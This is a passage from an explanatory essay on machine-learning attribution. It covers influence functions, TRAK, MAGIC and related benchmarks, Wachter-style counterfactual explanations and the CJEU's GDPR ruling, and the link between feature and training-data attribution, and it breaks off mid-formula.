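Datamodels require a great many trained models, but TRAK (2023) needs only a few. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, compresses each example's gradient into a short vector by random projection, and averages the resulting influence estimates over several trained copies. EK-FAC, the other method in most recent comparisons, stays closer to the original influence function but approximates the Hessian layer by layer, using products of much smaller matrices.

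Researchers often grade attribution methods with the linear datamodelling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe in *MAGIC*. They draw random subsets of the training data, each missing the same fraction of examples, and retrain a model on each subset to get the true outputs. The attribution method predicts those outputs without retraining, usually by adding up its scores for the missing examples. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true outputs, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and around 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

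Because only the order counts, a method can get a perfect score with badly wrong numbers. The influence estimates for the three single deletions are too small by a factor of three, but they would still score 1 because they put the outputs in the right order. Scale errors also occur in practice, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same axes as the true losses.

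### Do the top examples have to look similar?

The datamodelling score requires retraining many models, so cheaper tests are attractive. Hanawa and colleagues used three to compare their fourteen relevance metrics.

The model randomisation test is adapted from a test for saliency maps. It ranks the training examples once with a trained network and once with a random one, and the two rankings should be unrelated. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to distinguish them. The top-ranked example should still come from the same original class as the query. If cats and frogs now share a label, for example, the top-ranked example for a picture of a cat should still be a cat.

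| Metric | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of last hidden layers | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

The numbers are average success rates. Gradient cosine scores highest by a wide margin, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. They traced the influence function's poor result to a few training examples with very large gradients, which ranked highest for many different queries, regardless of class. Gradient cosine ignores gradient length, and a variant of the influence function that also ignores it scores 0.779 on the identical class test.

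Hanawa and colleagues present the randomisation test as a minimal check of faithfulness and the other two as checks of plausibility, so 0.372 should not be read as the influence function's accuracy. They worry that users will distrust a model if its explanation for "cat" is a picture of a dog. That worry is reasonable, but the picture of a dog may have influenced the prediction. When Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were dogs. An example can also influence a prediction by opposing it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a negative score means the model would be more confident without the example. A test that requires a matching class penalises a method for finding such cases.

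A method can also easily pass the identical class test without explaining anything. A program that picked a random training example with the predicted label would score a perfect 1.0 and would also pass the randomisation test, though it would do badly on the subclass test. Gradient cosine has a milder form of this advantage. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, it equals the cosine between the inputs multiplied by the cosine between the prediction errors, and the second cosine is never negative when the labels match.

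So gradient cosine is a good way to find a similar past case to show somebody, but the tests don't show whether that case, or the large-gradient examples chosen by the influence function, had much effect on the prediction. Examples with a high loss tend to have more influence, so the large-gradient examples may be outliers that really do affect every prediction. They may also be artefacts of the approximation, and only retraining can show which explanation is right.

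### Trouble in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, retrained networks from small to large to test the estimates. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. They were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test example and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

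Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer an explanation. They split the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining normally starts again from random ones. A network has many minima, so it may end up somewhere else entirely.
- The Hessian of a network often has no usable inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to its diagonal, which has the side effect of holding the parameters near their old values.
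- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. Retraining then partly measures the effect of extra training.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response is curved.
- The computer solves for H⁻¹ times the gradient only approximately.

In the three-case example, all of the error comes from the straight-line approximation. In the networks that Bae and colleagues studied, the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training contributed the most error, while the straight-line approximation and the solver usually contributed at most a tenth as much. This may help explain the good result for Koh and Liang's small network. After each deletion, they continued training from the existing parameters, which removes the error from the starting point.

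Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate the result of adjusting the finished network to stop fitting one example, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. This differs from what people had assumed influence functions estimate. The estimates are good on a wide variety of tasks. Bae and colleagues call the result of the adjustment the proximal Bregman response function and suggest it as an alternative gold standard.

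The reply is convincing as a diagnosis, and for some purposes answering the new question is just as useful. An engineer who wants a list of probably mislabelled examples doesn't need to know how a retrained network would behave, but other users do. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) imagines an artist whose work was used to train a model that later generates something related to it. The artist wants to know whether the model would have produced the same thing if it had never been trained on the work, and a local adjustment to the finished model doesn't answer that question.

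### Differentiating through training

Random variation also limits what leave-one-out can measure. Two training runs on identical data produce different networks because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. No attribution method can predict this variation from the data, and it may be larger than the effect of one example among a million.

Ilyas and Engstrom deal with this by fixing all the randomness. They ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, given the same starting parameters and the same order. Every output is then a deterministic function of the weights on the training examples, and a computer can differentiate it. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards from the final output through every training step, recording how each example's weight affected the update and how the update affected everything after it.

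This goes further than TracIn, which counts only the direct pushes. After two steps of training on the three cases, the pushes from A add up to 0.56. But A's first push also changes the gradients at the second step, and when that is included, the prediction rises at a rate of only 0.36 per unit of extra weight on A. As training continues, this rate falls and settles at −1/3, the same value the influence function gives. Extra weight on A then lowers the prediction, so removing A raises it. Unlike the influence function, this method doesn't require inverting a Hessian or assuming that training has finished.

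MAGIC's results are far better than those of earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the training images for a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures, MAGIC had a datamodelling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. The Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning, so it did not measure the influence of the text Google originally trained the model on.

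MAGIC has other limits too:

- Every query needs its own backward pass, which costs three to five times as much as training the model. For a single query that is still cheaper than TRAK or EK-FAC, but for thousands of queries it becomes much more expensive.
- The method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard training procedures don't. Engineers can modify them, or treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, in which case the data from those steps gets no scores.
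- An exact slope is still only a slope. The predictions got worse as the deleted share rose from 1% to 20%. In the three-case example, where one deletion removes a third of the data, MAGIC would still estimate 1/3 for a true change of 1.

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm for differentiating through large training runs and used it to choose training data for models of up to two billion parameters.

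In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute the influence of every example on a weighted mixture of outputs instead of on a single one. They reconstruct approximate scores for all the queries from a few well-chosen mixtures. They report better results than other methods given the same amount of computation, on the CIFAR-10 network and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

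Gunn objects to adding up scores at all. Influence functions, datamodels and MAGIC all assume that the effect of deleting a group is the sum of the effects of deleting its members. For the duplicated case C, the two separate effects add up to 0.4, but deleting both copies lowers the prediction by 1.2. The artist's pictures probably resemble each other, so this is the normal situation. A good datamodelling score does little to rule out this error, because a random subset rarely contains all the copies of anything.

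Gunn's alternative keeps the higher-order terms, which describe how examples interact. Even the second-order terms for a trillion examples would be too many to store, so the method repeats training with random complex numbers as the data weights and stores a compressed summary. Gunn proves that the predictions can reach any desired accuracy if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Halving the error takes about four times the computation. So far, Gunn has checked the stability assumption only in minimal experiments with microgpt, a toy language model.

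### Finding the source of a language model's knowledge

Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), they read the top-ranked training texts and found that the scores followed surface features more than meaning. Reading the top-ranked texts is a weak test, though, because a text can look relevant without having had any effect on the prediction. Judging a saliency map by eye has much the same problem.

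Sindlinger and colleagues therefore controlled what the model could learn. They used a parser to remove every sentence with a particular grammatical pattern from the training text, such as "the boy hurt himself" as opposed to "the boy hurt herself". They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then kept the test sentences that only the first model got right, since it presumably learned to handle these from the removed sentences. For each test sentence, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set. The models were small by current standards and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

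The best influence method found the right sentences 86% of the time for constructions like "there are few cars", up to 51% for two other patterns, and only 30% for "himself" and "herself". BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query, got 100% on that last pattern. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still partly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it plausibly helps a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

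Facts were harder to trace. For statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", at most 35% of the top ten sentences met the strict criterion of mentioning both names. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names and 19% mentioned both. The scores may be poor, or the model may rely on something other than sentences that state the fact, in which case there may be no single sentence that taught it the fact. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since removing all the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-documented facts by less than four percentage points.

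Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid this problem by using invented facts. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on made-up functions, each of which always returns one value, so the documents about a function were the only possible source of the answer. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each function had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC dropped from 70% to 45% over the same change. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents in the same format as the query, TRAK's score fell to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

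Part of the cause is the usual training loss. For a token with probability p, this loss is −log p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the gradient at the decisive token is almost zero, so a document's score comes mainly from its other words. Yu and colleagues replaced this loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks that factor. They also averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Either change alone raised this to about a third, and both together raised it to 100%. Across methods and datasets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

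The benchmark measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. When 50 documents teach the same fact, each one is redundant, so a small score for each can be correct. But finding all 50 is more useful for tracing the fact to its sources. Changing the loss also helped by a factor of up to 4.9 in a retraining test on a separate benchmark, so its benefit extends beyond finding matching documents.

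### Using the scores to change a model

Language model developers would like to use attribution to choose training data, but the evidence so far suggests some caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data. The paper compares deletion and reweighting with rewriting the responses in the influential examples.

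Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue for using attribution in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. But they distinguish a document's past contribution from its future value. A text that taught a model basic arithmetic may be useless to it a month later, while a text that was too advanced at first may have become useful. The most influential examples from one training run are therefore not necessarily the ones to add to the next. Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they propose using attribution to find general properties of useful text, which developers could then test on new data against methods that need less computation, counting the computation used for attribution.

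Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of next-word prediction. Scoring whole documents worked poorly because each score mixed toxic passages with common function words and outliers. They then scored individual tokens, subtracted the scores for non-toxic queries, and penalised the worst 2% of tokens during training. This cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models of up to a billion parameters, while fluency stayed close to normal. All of those models were trained on the same body of text, so it is unclear whether the approach would work with other text. It is also unclear whether an ordinary toxicity classifier would do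 as well with less computation.

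## Is a counterfactual explanation about the input or about an instance?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses this example to propose counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. The explanations should help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the model works.

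### The closest possible world

The general form of the statement is roughly this:

> The model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂, … If their values had been v₁′, v₂′, … instead, and nothing else had changed, the model would have returned score p′.

Many different changes to an input would usually alter the prediction, and the ideal one is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophical work on "if" statements by David Lewis and others. A counterfactual explanation describes the model and needn't match how the world works. If a model gave higher scores to Capricorns, it would be correct to tell an applicant that a birthday in early January would have got them the loan.

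The search for the changed values looks much like training, except that it adjusts the input x and keeps the weights fixed:

> find the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output far from the desired output y′, and the second penalises an input far from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

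In the three-case example, let the prediction be an applicant's score and let the pass mark be 3.5. The query (2, 1) scores 3 and fails. Let d be the sum of the absolute changes. With λ = 1, the best compromise raises the first feature by 0.09, for a score of 3.125, and with λ = 10 it raises it by 0.35, for a score of 3.46. As λ grows, the change approaches 0.375, which gives exactly 3.5, so the counterfactual is (2.375, 1). The second feature stays at 1 because raising it by the same amount adds only a quarter as much to the score.

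The answer depends on how distance is measured. With the squared Euclidean distance, the search would raise the first feature by 0.353 and the second by 0.088, because squaring penalizes one larger change more than several small ones. Wachter and colleagues prefer absolute changes because they tend to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short. They also divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the dataset (its median absolute deviation), so a change counts as large only if it is large for that feature.

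They tested this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For each of five students, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. The plain squared distance gave grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for two of the students. Grade-point averages vary much less than exam scores, so the plain distance treated large changes in them as small. With the recommended distance, the grade-point averages did not change. The first student's prediction was slightly above average and would have been average with an LSAT score of 34 instead of 39.

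For both Black students among the five, the counterfactual changed the student's race as well as the exam score. One of them would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the LSAT instead of 28. This is direct evidence that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network but did not change race, so the absence of a feature from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

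### What varies and what the user sees

Hanawa and colleagues list these counterfactuals as the contrasting kind of instance-based explanation, and Ye and colleagues cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell as an example of instance-based interpretation. Yet the method alters the input being explained and never retrieves a training case. It uses at most a few summary statistics from the data, such as the spread of each feature.

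The original paper supports both views. Wachter and colleagues call x′ a "synthetic data point", and it is a whole instance, with a value for every feature, like cases A, B and C. But they find it "by holding w fixed", where w is the weights, so the influence of the training examples stays fixed too. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses "counterfactual" for the constructed data point and "counterfactual explanation" for the plain-language statement of what to change. In those terms, the counterfactual (2.375, 1) is an instance, and the counterfactual explanation, which is to raise the first feature by 0.375, is about the input.

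The disagreement mostly disappears if we ask separately what a method varies and what it shows to the user:

| | Shows scores | Shows whole cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies the input** | Erasure, integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME | Wachter-style counterfactuals |
| **Varies the training set** | Leave-one-out effects, influence functions, datamodels | The smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse the decision |

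A Wachter-style counterfactual is therefore about the input in one sense and about an instance in the other. Hanawa and colleagues classify by column, while the usual split between input attribution and training data attribution goes by row. The table doesn't cover a closeness metric that retrieves a similar past case, because such a metric varies nothing. An influence score moves to the right-hand column when an interface displays the top-ranked example instead of its score.

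For a linear model, the columns differ very little. The applicant is half a point short and the slope for the first feature is 4/3, so the counterfactual change is 0.5 divided by 4/3, or 0.375. This calculation doesn't work when the function is curved. Wachter and colleagues give an example with a wavy curve. A straight line that matches the curve at the current input gives an output of −10 at x = −2.5, where the true output is 91.5. The counterfactual gives a value that works, 2.15. They acknowledge that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

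### Changing the training set instead

The rows differ even for a linear model. The applicant would also have passed if the bank had trained the model without case A, because retraining on B and C alone gives a score of 4. So this decision has at least two true counterfactuals, one about the applicant's first feature and one about case A.

The counterfactual about the input is more useful to the applicant, who may be able to raise the feature's value but can't delete anything from the bank's data. The counterfactual about the instance shows the model's owner that the decision depends on a single record. If the outcome in that record turns out to be wrong, the applicant also has a good reason to contest the decision, which no change to the query could have revealed.

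Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. Trying every subset is impossible, so they estimate the effect of removing each example with an influence function, sort the examples by that estimate, and add them to the set until their estimated combined effect pushes the prediction across the decision threshold. A refined version recalculates the estimates and looks for a smaller set inside the first one. It takes 2.3 passes on average and often shrinks the set considerably, for instance from 247 examples to 151 on film reviews.

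They checked the sets by retraining simple text classifiers (regularised logistic regression) without them. On film reviews, with word counts as features, the method found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and removing it nearly always flipped the prediction. On student essays, it found a set for only 12%. On tweets, with features from the language model BERT, it found sets for 90% of the test cases, but retraining flipped only 68%. Influence estimates work well for these models, so the method would probably do worse on deep networks.

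One of their examples shows how somebody might use such a set. The classifier wrongly labelled a review negative when it praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training review, a complaint about a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the prediction. The two reviews share some vocabulary and little else, which is a fair reason to doubt the prediction. But a small set doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. Yang, Jain and Wallace say that its implications are not entirely clear, and that several different sets may each be enough to flip the same prediction.

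Correcting a label is often more natural than deleting a record. In the three-case example, the query's predicted score happens to equal the sum of A's and C's outcomes, so raising either outcome by half a point would bring the score to 3.5. Deleting C would lower the score, so a search for examples to remove would never select C, even though an error in C's outcome could be the only reason the applicant failed.

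Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, search for the smallest set of training labels to change in order to flip a prediction. They find that relabelling usually requires fewer examples than removal, often under 2% of the training set. They claim in the abstract that relabelling under 2% can "always" flip a prediction, but their results don't support this. On loan-default data, the algorithm found a set for 61% of test cases, and retraining flipped the prediction for 49%.

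In another experiment, they gave the loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and then falsely marked 90% of the creditworthy tag X applicants as defaulters. For misclassified tag X applicants, on average 60% of the examples in the resulting sets were falsified records, compared with 23% for tag Y. An input counterfactual might have shown that the tag mattered, as it did with race for the law students, but it couldn't have identified the false records.

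Training examples can also affect the counterfactual itself. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) examines which examples most influence an explanation, or a related quantity such as the cost of recourse, meaning how much a person would have to change to get the decision they want. Deleting case B leaves the applicant's score at 3 and the decision unchanged. But it changes the weights to 1 and 1, so the applicant would have to raise the first feature by 0.5 instead of 0.375 to reverse the decision.

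### Too many answers, and some impossible ones

The applicant could also pass by raising the second feature by 1.5, or by countless combinations of changes to both features, and whoever writes the explanation can choose which to mention. A lender could truthfully mention a feature that the applicant can't change and leave out one that they can. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which the search can produce by starting from different random points. This is reasonable, but it weakens one of the proposal's advantages, that companies can explain decisions without revealing their models. An applicant who knows that the model is linear and that they were half a point short can divide 0.5 by 0.375 and by 1.5 to get both weights. Wachter and colleagues assume that the number of counterfactuals a company has to provide will be limited.

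Some counterfactuals also describe changes that nobody could make, such as the grade-point average of −1.6. Limits on each feature can prevent values like that, but features that depend on one another are harder to handle. Somebody who changes careers to earn more may then have less time in their current job, which the model may penalise. The method does not represent such connections. Wachter and colleagues reply that building an accurate causal model is very difficult, and that a counterfactual can be useful without one. If the bank has recorded the applicant's income incorrectly, for example, it doesn't matter whether the applicant could really have earned more. For people who want to act on the advice, they suggest that the company could promise the better decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain time.

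Another solution is to use a real case. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines the counterfactual as the nearest training example whose label differs from the model's prediction for the query, often called the nearest unlike neighbour. This guarantees that the counterfactual is realistic and makes it instance-based in the ordinary sense. But a case that is realistic for somebody else may not be achievable for the applicant, and the nearest such case may be far away. With a pass mark of 3.5 there is no such case, because none of the three training cases has an outcome that high.

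Another problem with using recorded labels is that the model may give the chosen neighbour the same decision as the query. Suppose the pass mark is 1.2, so the query passes. The nearest case with a failing outcome is A, whose outcome is 1, but the model predicts 4/3 for A and so would pass it too. An applicant shown A as the counterfactual would get a false idea of where the model's decision changes. An easy fix is to also require that the model give the neighbour a different decision.

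*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead of the search for counterfactuals, aiming to make the model's counterfactuals plausible and possible to act on. During training, the method repeatedly generates counterfactuals for some examples and feeds them back into training along with real examples of the target class. This may help organisations building a new model, but it can't explain decisions an existing model has already made.

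I find the objection from adversarial examples the hardest to dismiss. These are inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a model give a different answer. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that people can hardly see the difference, and an image classifier will assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that finding the smallest such change is the same mathematical problem as finding a counterfactual. They reply that the usual attacks spread small changes over many variables, while their distance measure favours large changes to a few. They also suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real images and so don't describe a "possible" world. This reply seems good enough for a loan application with ten fields. For photographs, they concede that counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them as explanations.

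An adversarial example does show that the model would have given a different answer if the input had been changed. It can even expose a serious weakness, but it contains nothing that people could recognise as a reason for the model's answer.

### European law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding introductory text. Wachter and colleagues recommended that companies provide counterfactual explanations anyway.

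The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since taken a different view of the law. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its judgment in case C-203/22, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, holds that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case.

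The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", which comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. This mattered here because the information the customer received suggested that her credit was very good. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Under paragraph 62, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result.

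That is very close to a Wachter-style counterfactual, although the Court doesn't use the term. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the paragraph as accepting counterfactuals as an adequate way to explain a black-box decision, and thinks they may be suitable beyond this case. But the paragraph leaves the finding to the national court, and doesn't require counterfactuals or say that one is always enough. Radtke also discusses Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, doesn't already provide one. He concludes that the judgment reduces the need for Article 86, though the article could still matter for explaining the AI system's role in the decision.

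The Court was referring to changes in the customer's own data, the case in the top row of the table. A training-set counterfactual would often show one customer another customer's record. If a company believes an explanation contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, the judgment requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

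Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) warns that counterfactual explanations of black-box models may be slow and expensive to produce and still be only approximate. This seems too pessimistic for a model with a moderate number of inputs. A company can check any proposed counterfactual exactly by running the model on it once, provided it has kept the version that made the decision. Showing that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, but the judgment doesn't require the smallest change.

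## Are the two kinds of attribution the same calculation?

Searching for a change to an applicant's data that would flip a decision is similar to searching for a change to the training data that would flip it. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that methods that score features and methods that score training examples share three techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score. Their argument also covers a third family, component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as neurons.

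Many of the well-known methods have a counterpart on the other side:

| Technique | Scores features | Scores training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Average over all orders of adding items | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn |
| Fit a linear model to on/off patterns | LIME | Datamodels |

Zhang and colleagues think that separate research communities invented similar methods under different names, and that a gap in such a table suggests an idea worth trying.

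Some pairs of methods match very closely. SHAP and Data Shapley use the same formula with different players. Choosing how far from the original input to look in LIME corresponds to choosing how much of the training data each subset keeps in datamodels. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, suggest that large subsets bring out the effects of a few individual images, and small subsets the effects of large groups.

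Integrated gradients and TracIn are less alike. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as the integrated gradients of training data, and both methods use the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the slopes along a path add up to the difference between its ends. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the scores in an idealised version of TracIn add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training. But the path in integrated gradients runs through possible inputs, from the baseline to the query, while TracIn's runs through the model's parameters. The training set stays the same along TracIn's path, whereas removal-based methods change it, a contrast that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) also draws. The training run determines TracIn's path, so a different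 random seed gives different scores.

### One prediction, two sums

For least squares, the two kinds of attribution come from a single expression. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per case, y the column of outcomes and x the query. The weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so

> prediction = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ y

We can multiply this out from either end. Starting from the right gives the weights, 4/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by the query's values splits the prediction over features:

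> 4/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 8/3 + 1/3 = 3

Starting from the left keeps the outcomes until last. In the three-case example, (XᵀX)⁻¹ has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so x(XᵀX)⁻¹ is (1, 0). Multiplying that by Xᵀ gives one number per training case: 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. These numbers multiply the outcomes:

> 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

This makes sense because the query's features are the sum of A's and C's, (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and the model adds their outcomes too.

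If we don't add anything up, we get a table with both splits in its margins:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature of the query | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Second feature of the query | −1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each split accounts for the whole prediction, just as a shop can divide its yearly sales by product or by month. So it would be a mistake to add the first feature's 8/3 to case C's 2, or to ask whether the features or the examples contributed more.

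The split over examples exists for any linear smoother, a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of training outcomes. A nearest-neighbour model is the simplest: it averages the outcomes of the k closest cases, so each gets a weight of 1/k. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, show how to get the weights for several other models:

- Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and kernel ridge regression, its curved version, give them directly.
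- A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that land in the same leaf as the query. The weights follow from counting, and none is negative.
- Boosted trees need a more involved procedure, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- For a neural network with a linear last layer, they treat the earlier layers as fixed and run a ridge regression on their outputs. This reproduces the network's predictions with over 99% accuracy.

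In the last three cases, though, training used the outcomes to build the trees or the earlier layers, so correcting one outcome and retraining could change the weights themselves. In ordinary least squares, the weights depend only on the features.

Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors work on economic forecasting, where a model may have hundreds of correlated predictors but few past quarters to learn from. This makes a split over quarters easier to read than one over predictors. When their models forecast US inflation for the third quarter of 2020, some predicted as low as −5%, but the actual figure was 4.5%. The weights showed that the models relied heavily on the end of 2008, when oil prices had also collapsed. *LGB+* (2026) applies the same split to a forecast of the gap between long and short interest rates. An analyst would learn much less from thousands of small weights on unrelated people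 or pictures.

### A contribution is not a deletion effect

Case A contributes +1 to the prediction, yet deleting A raises the prediction from 3 to 4. The +1 is the effect of A's outcome alone, so if we change that outcome from 1 to 0 and retrain, the prediction falls to 2. Deleting A also removes its features, and so their effect on the first weight. The university lecture *Instance explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) gives the corresponding weights for predictions on the training cases themselves, and defines them as the rate at which a prediction changes with a recorded outcome.

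Setting an outcome to 0 is a choice of baseline, like a black image in integrated gradients. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, carry that idea over to training data. They keep every training example's features, move the outcomes gradually from baseline values to the recorded ones, and add up each example's effect along the way. This is a closer relative of integrated gradients than TracIn is. For least squares, an example's score is its weight times the difference between its outcome and the baseline:

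| Baseline outcomes for A, B, C | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 (the average outcome) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/3, 1/3, 5/3 (the model's own predictions) | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the influence function's estimates, with the signs reversed because the original estimates were for removing examples. Yang, Gu and Sun prove that this holds generally for squared error, where the influence function has a hidden baseline that replaces each outcome with the model's own prediction. An example that the model fits perfectly therefore always scores 0. They find this counterintuitive and give the example of a training point right beside the query. Removing it leaves the fitted curve unchanged because its neighbours hold the curve in place. The score of 0 correctly describes the effect of deleting the point, but is misleading about which data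 support the prediction.

### Rows, columns and cells

Covert and Lee compare the two kinds of removal using the data table: removing a feature holds out a column, and removing an example holds out a row. The comparison is helpful, but it hides a difference. Erasure normally changes one value in the query and leaves the trained model alone. Holding out a whole column means training without it:

| Feature removed | Prediction after erasing it from the query | Prediction after retraining without it |
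|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second | 8/3 | 3 |

Retraining adjusts the remaining feature's weight, which can make up for some of the missing feature's contribution. Without the second feature, the first gets a weight of 3/2 and the prediction doesn't change. So the right-hand column is the true counterpart of leave-one-out retraining, while most input attribution estimates something closer to the middle column.

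Sometimes the item to score is a block of the table rather than a whole row or column. *2D-Shapley* (Liu, Just et al., 2023) gives the example of two banks and two online retailers in two regions that together train a credit-scoring model. The banks record different features from the retailers, and each region has its own customers, so each company supplies one block. Most models can't train on a table with a block missing, so an ordinary Shapley calculation would have to fill the gap with guesses. It would also treat all the blocks as interchangeable, even if one held temperatures and another held humidity readings.

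Their solution uses only complete tables. If h(S, F) is the performance of a model trained on rows S and columns F, the contribution of block (i, j) is

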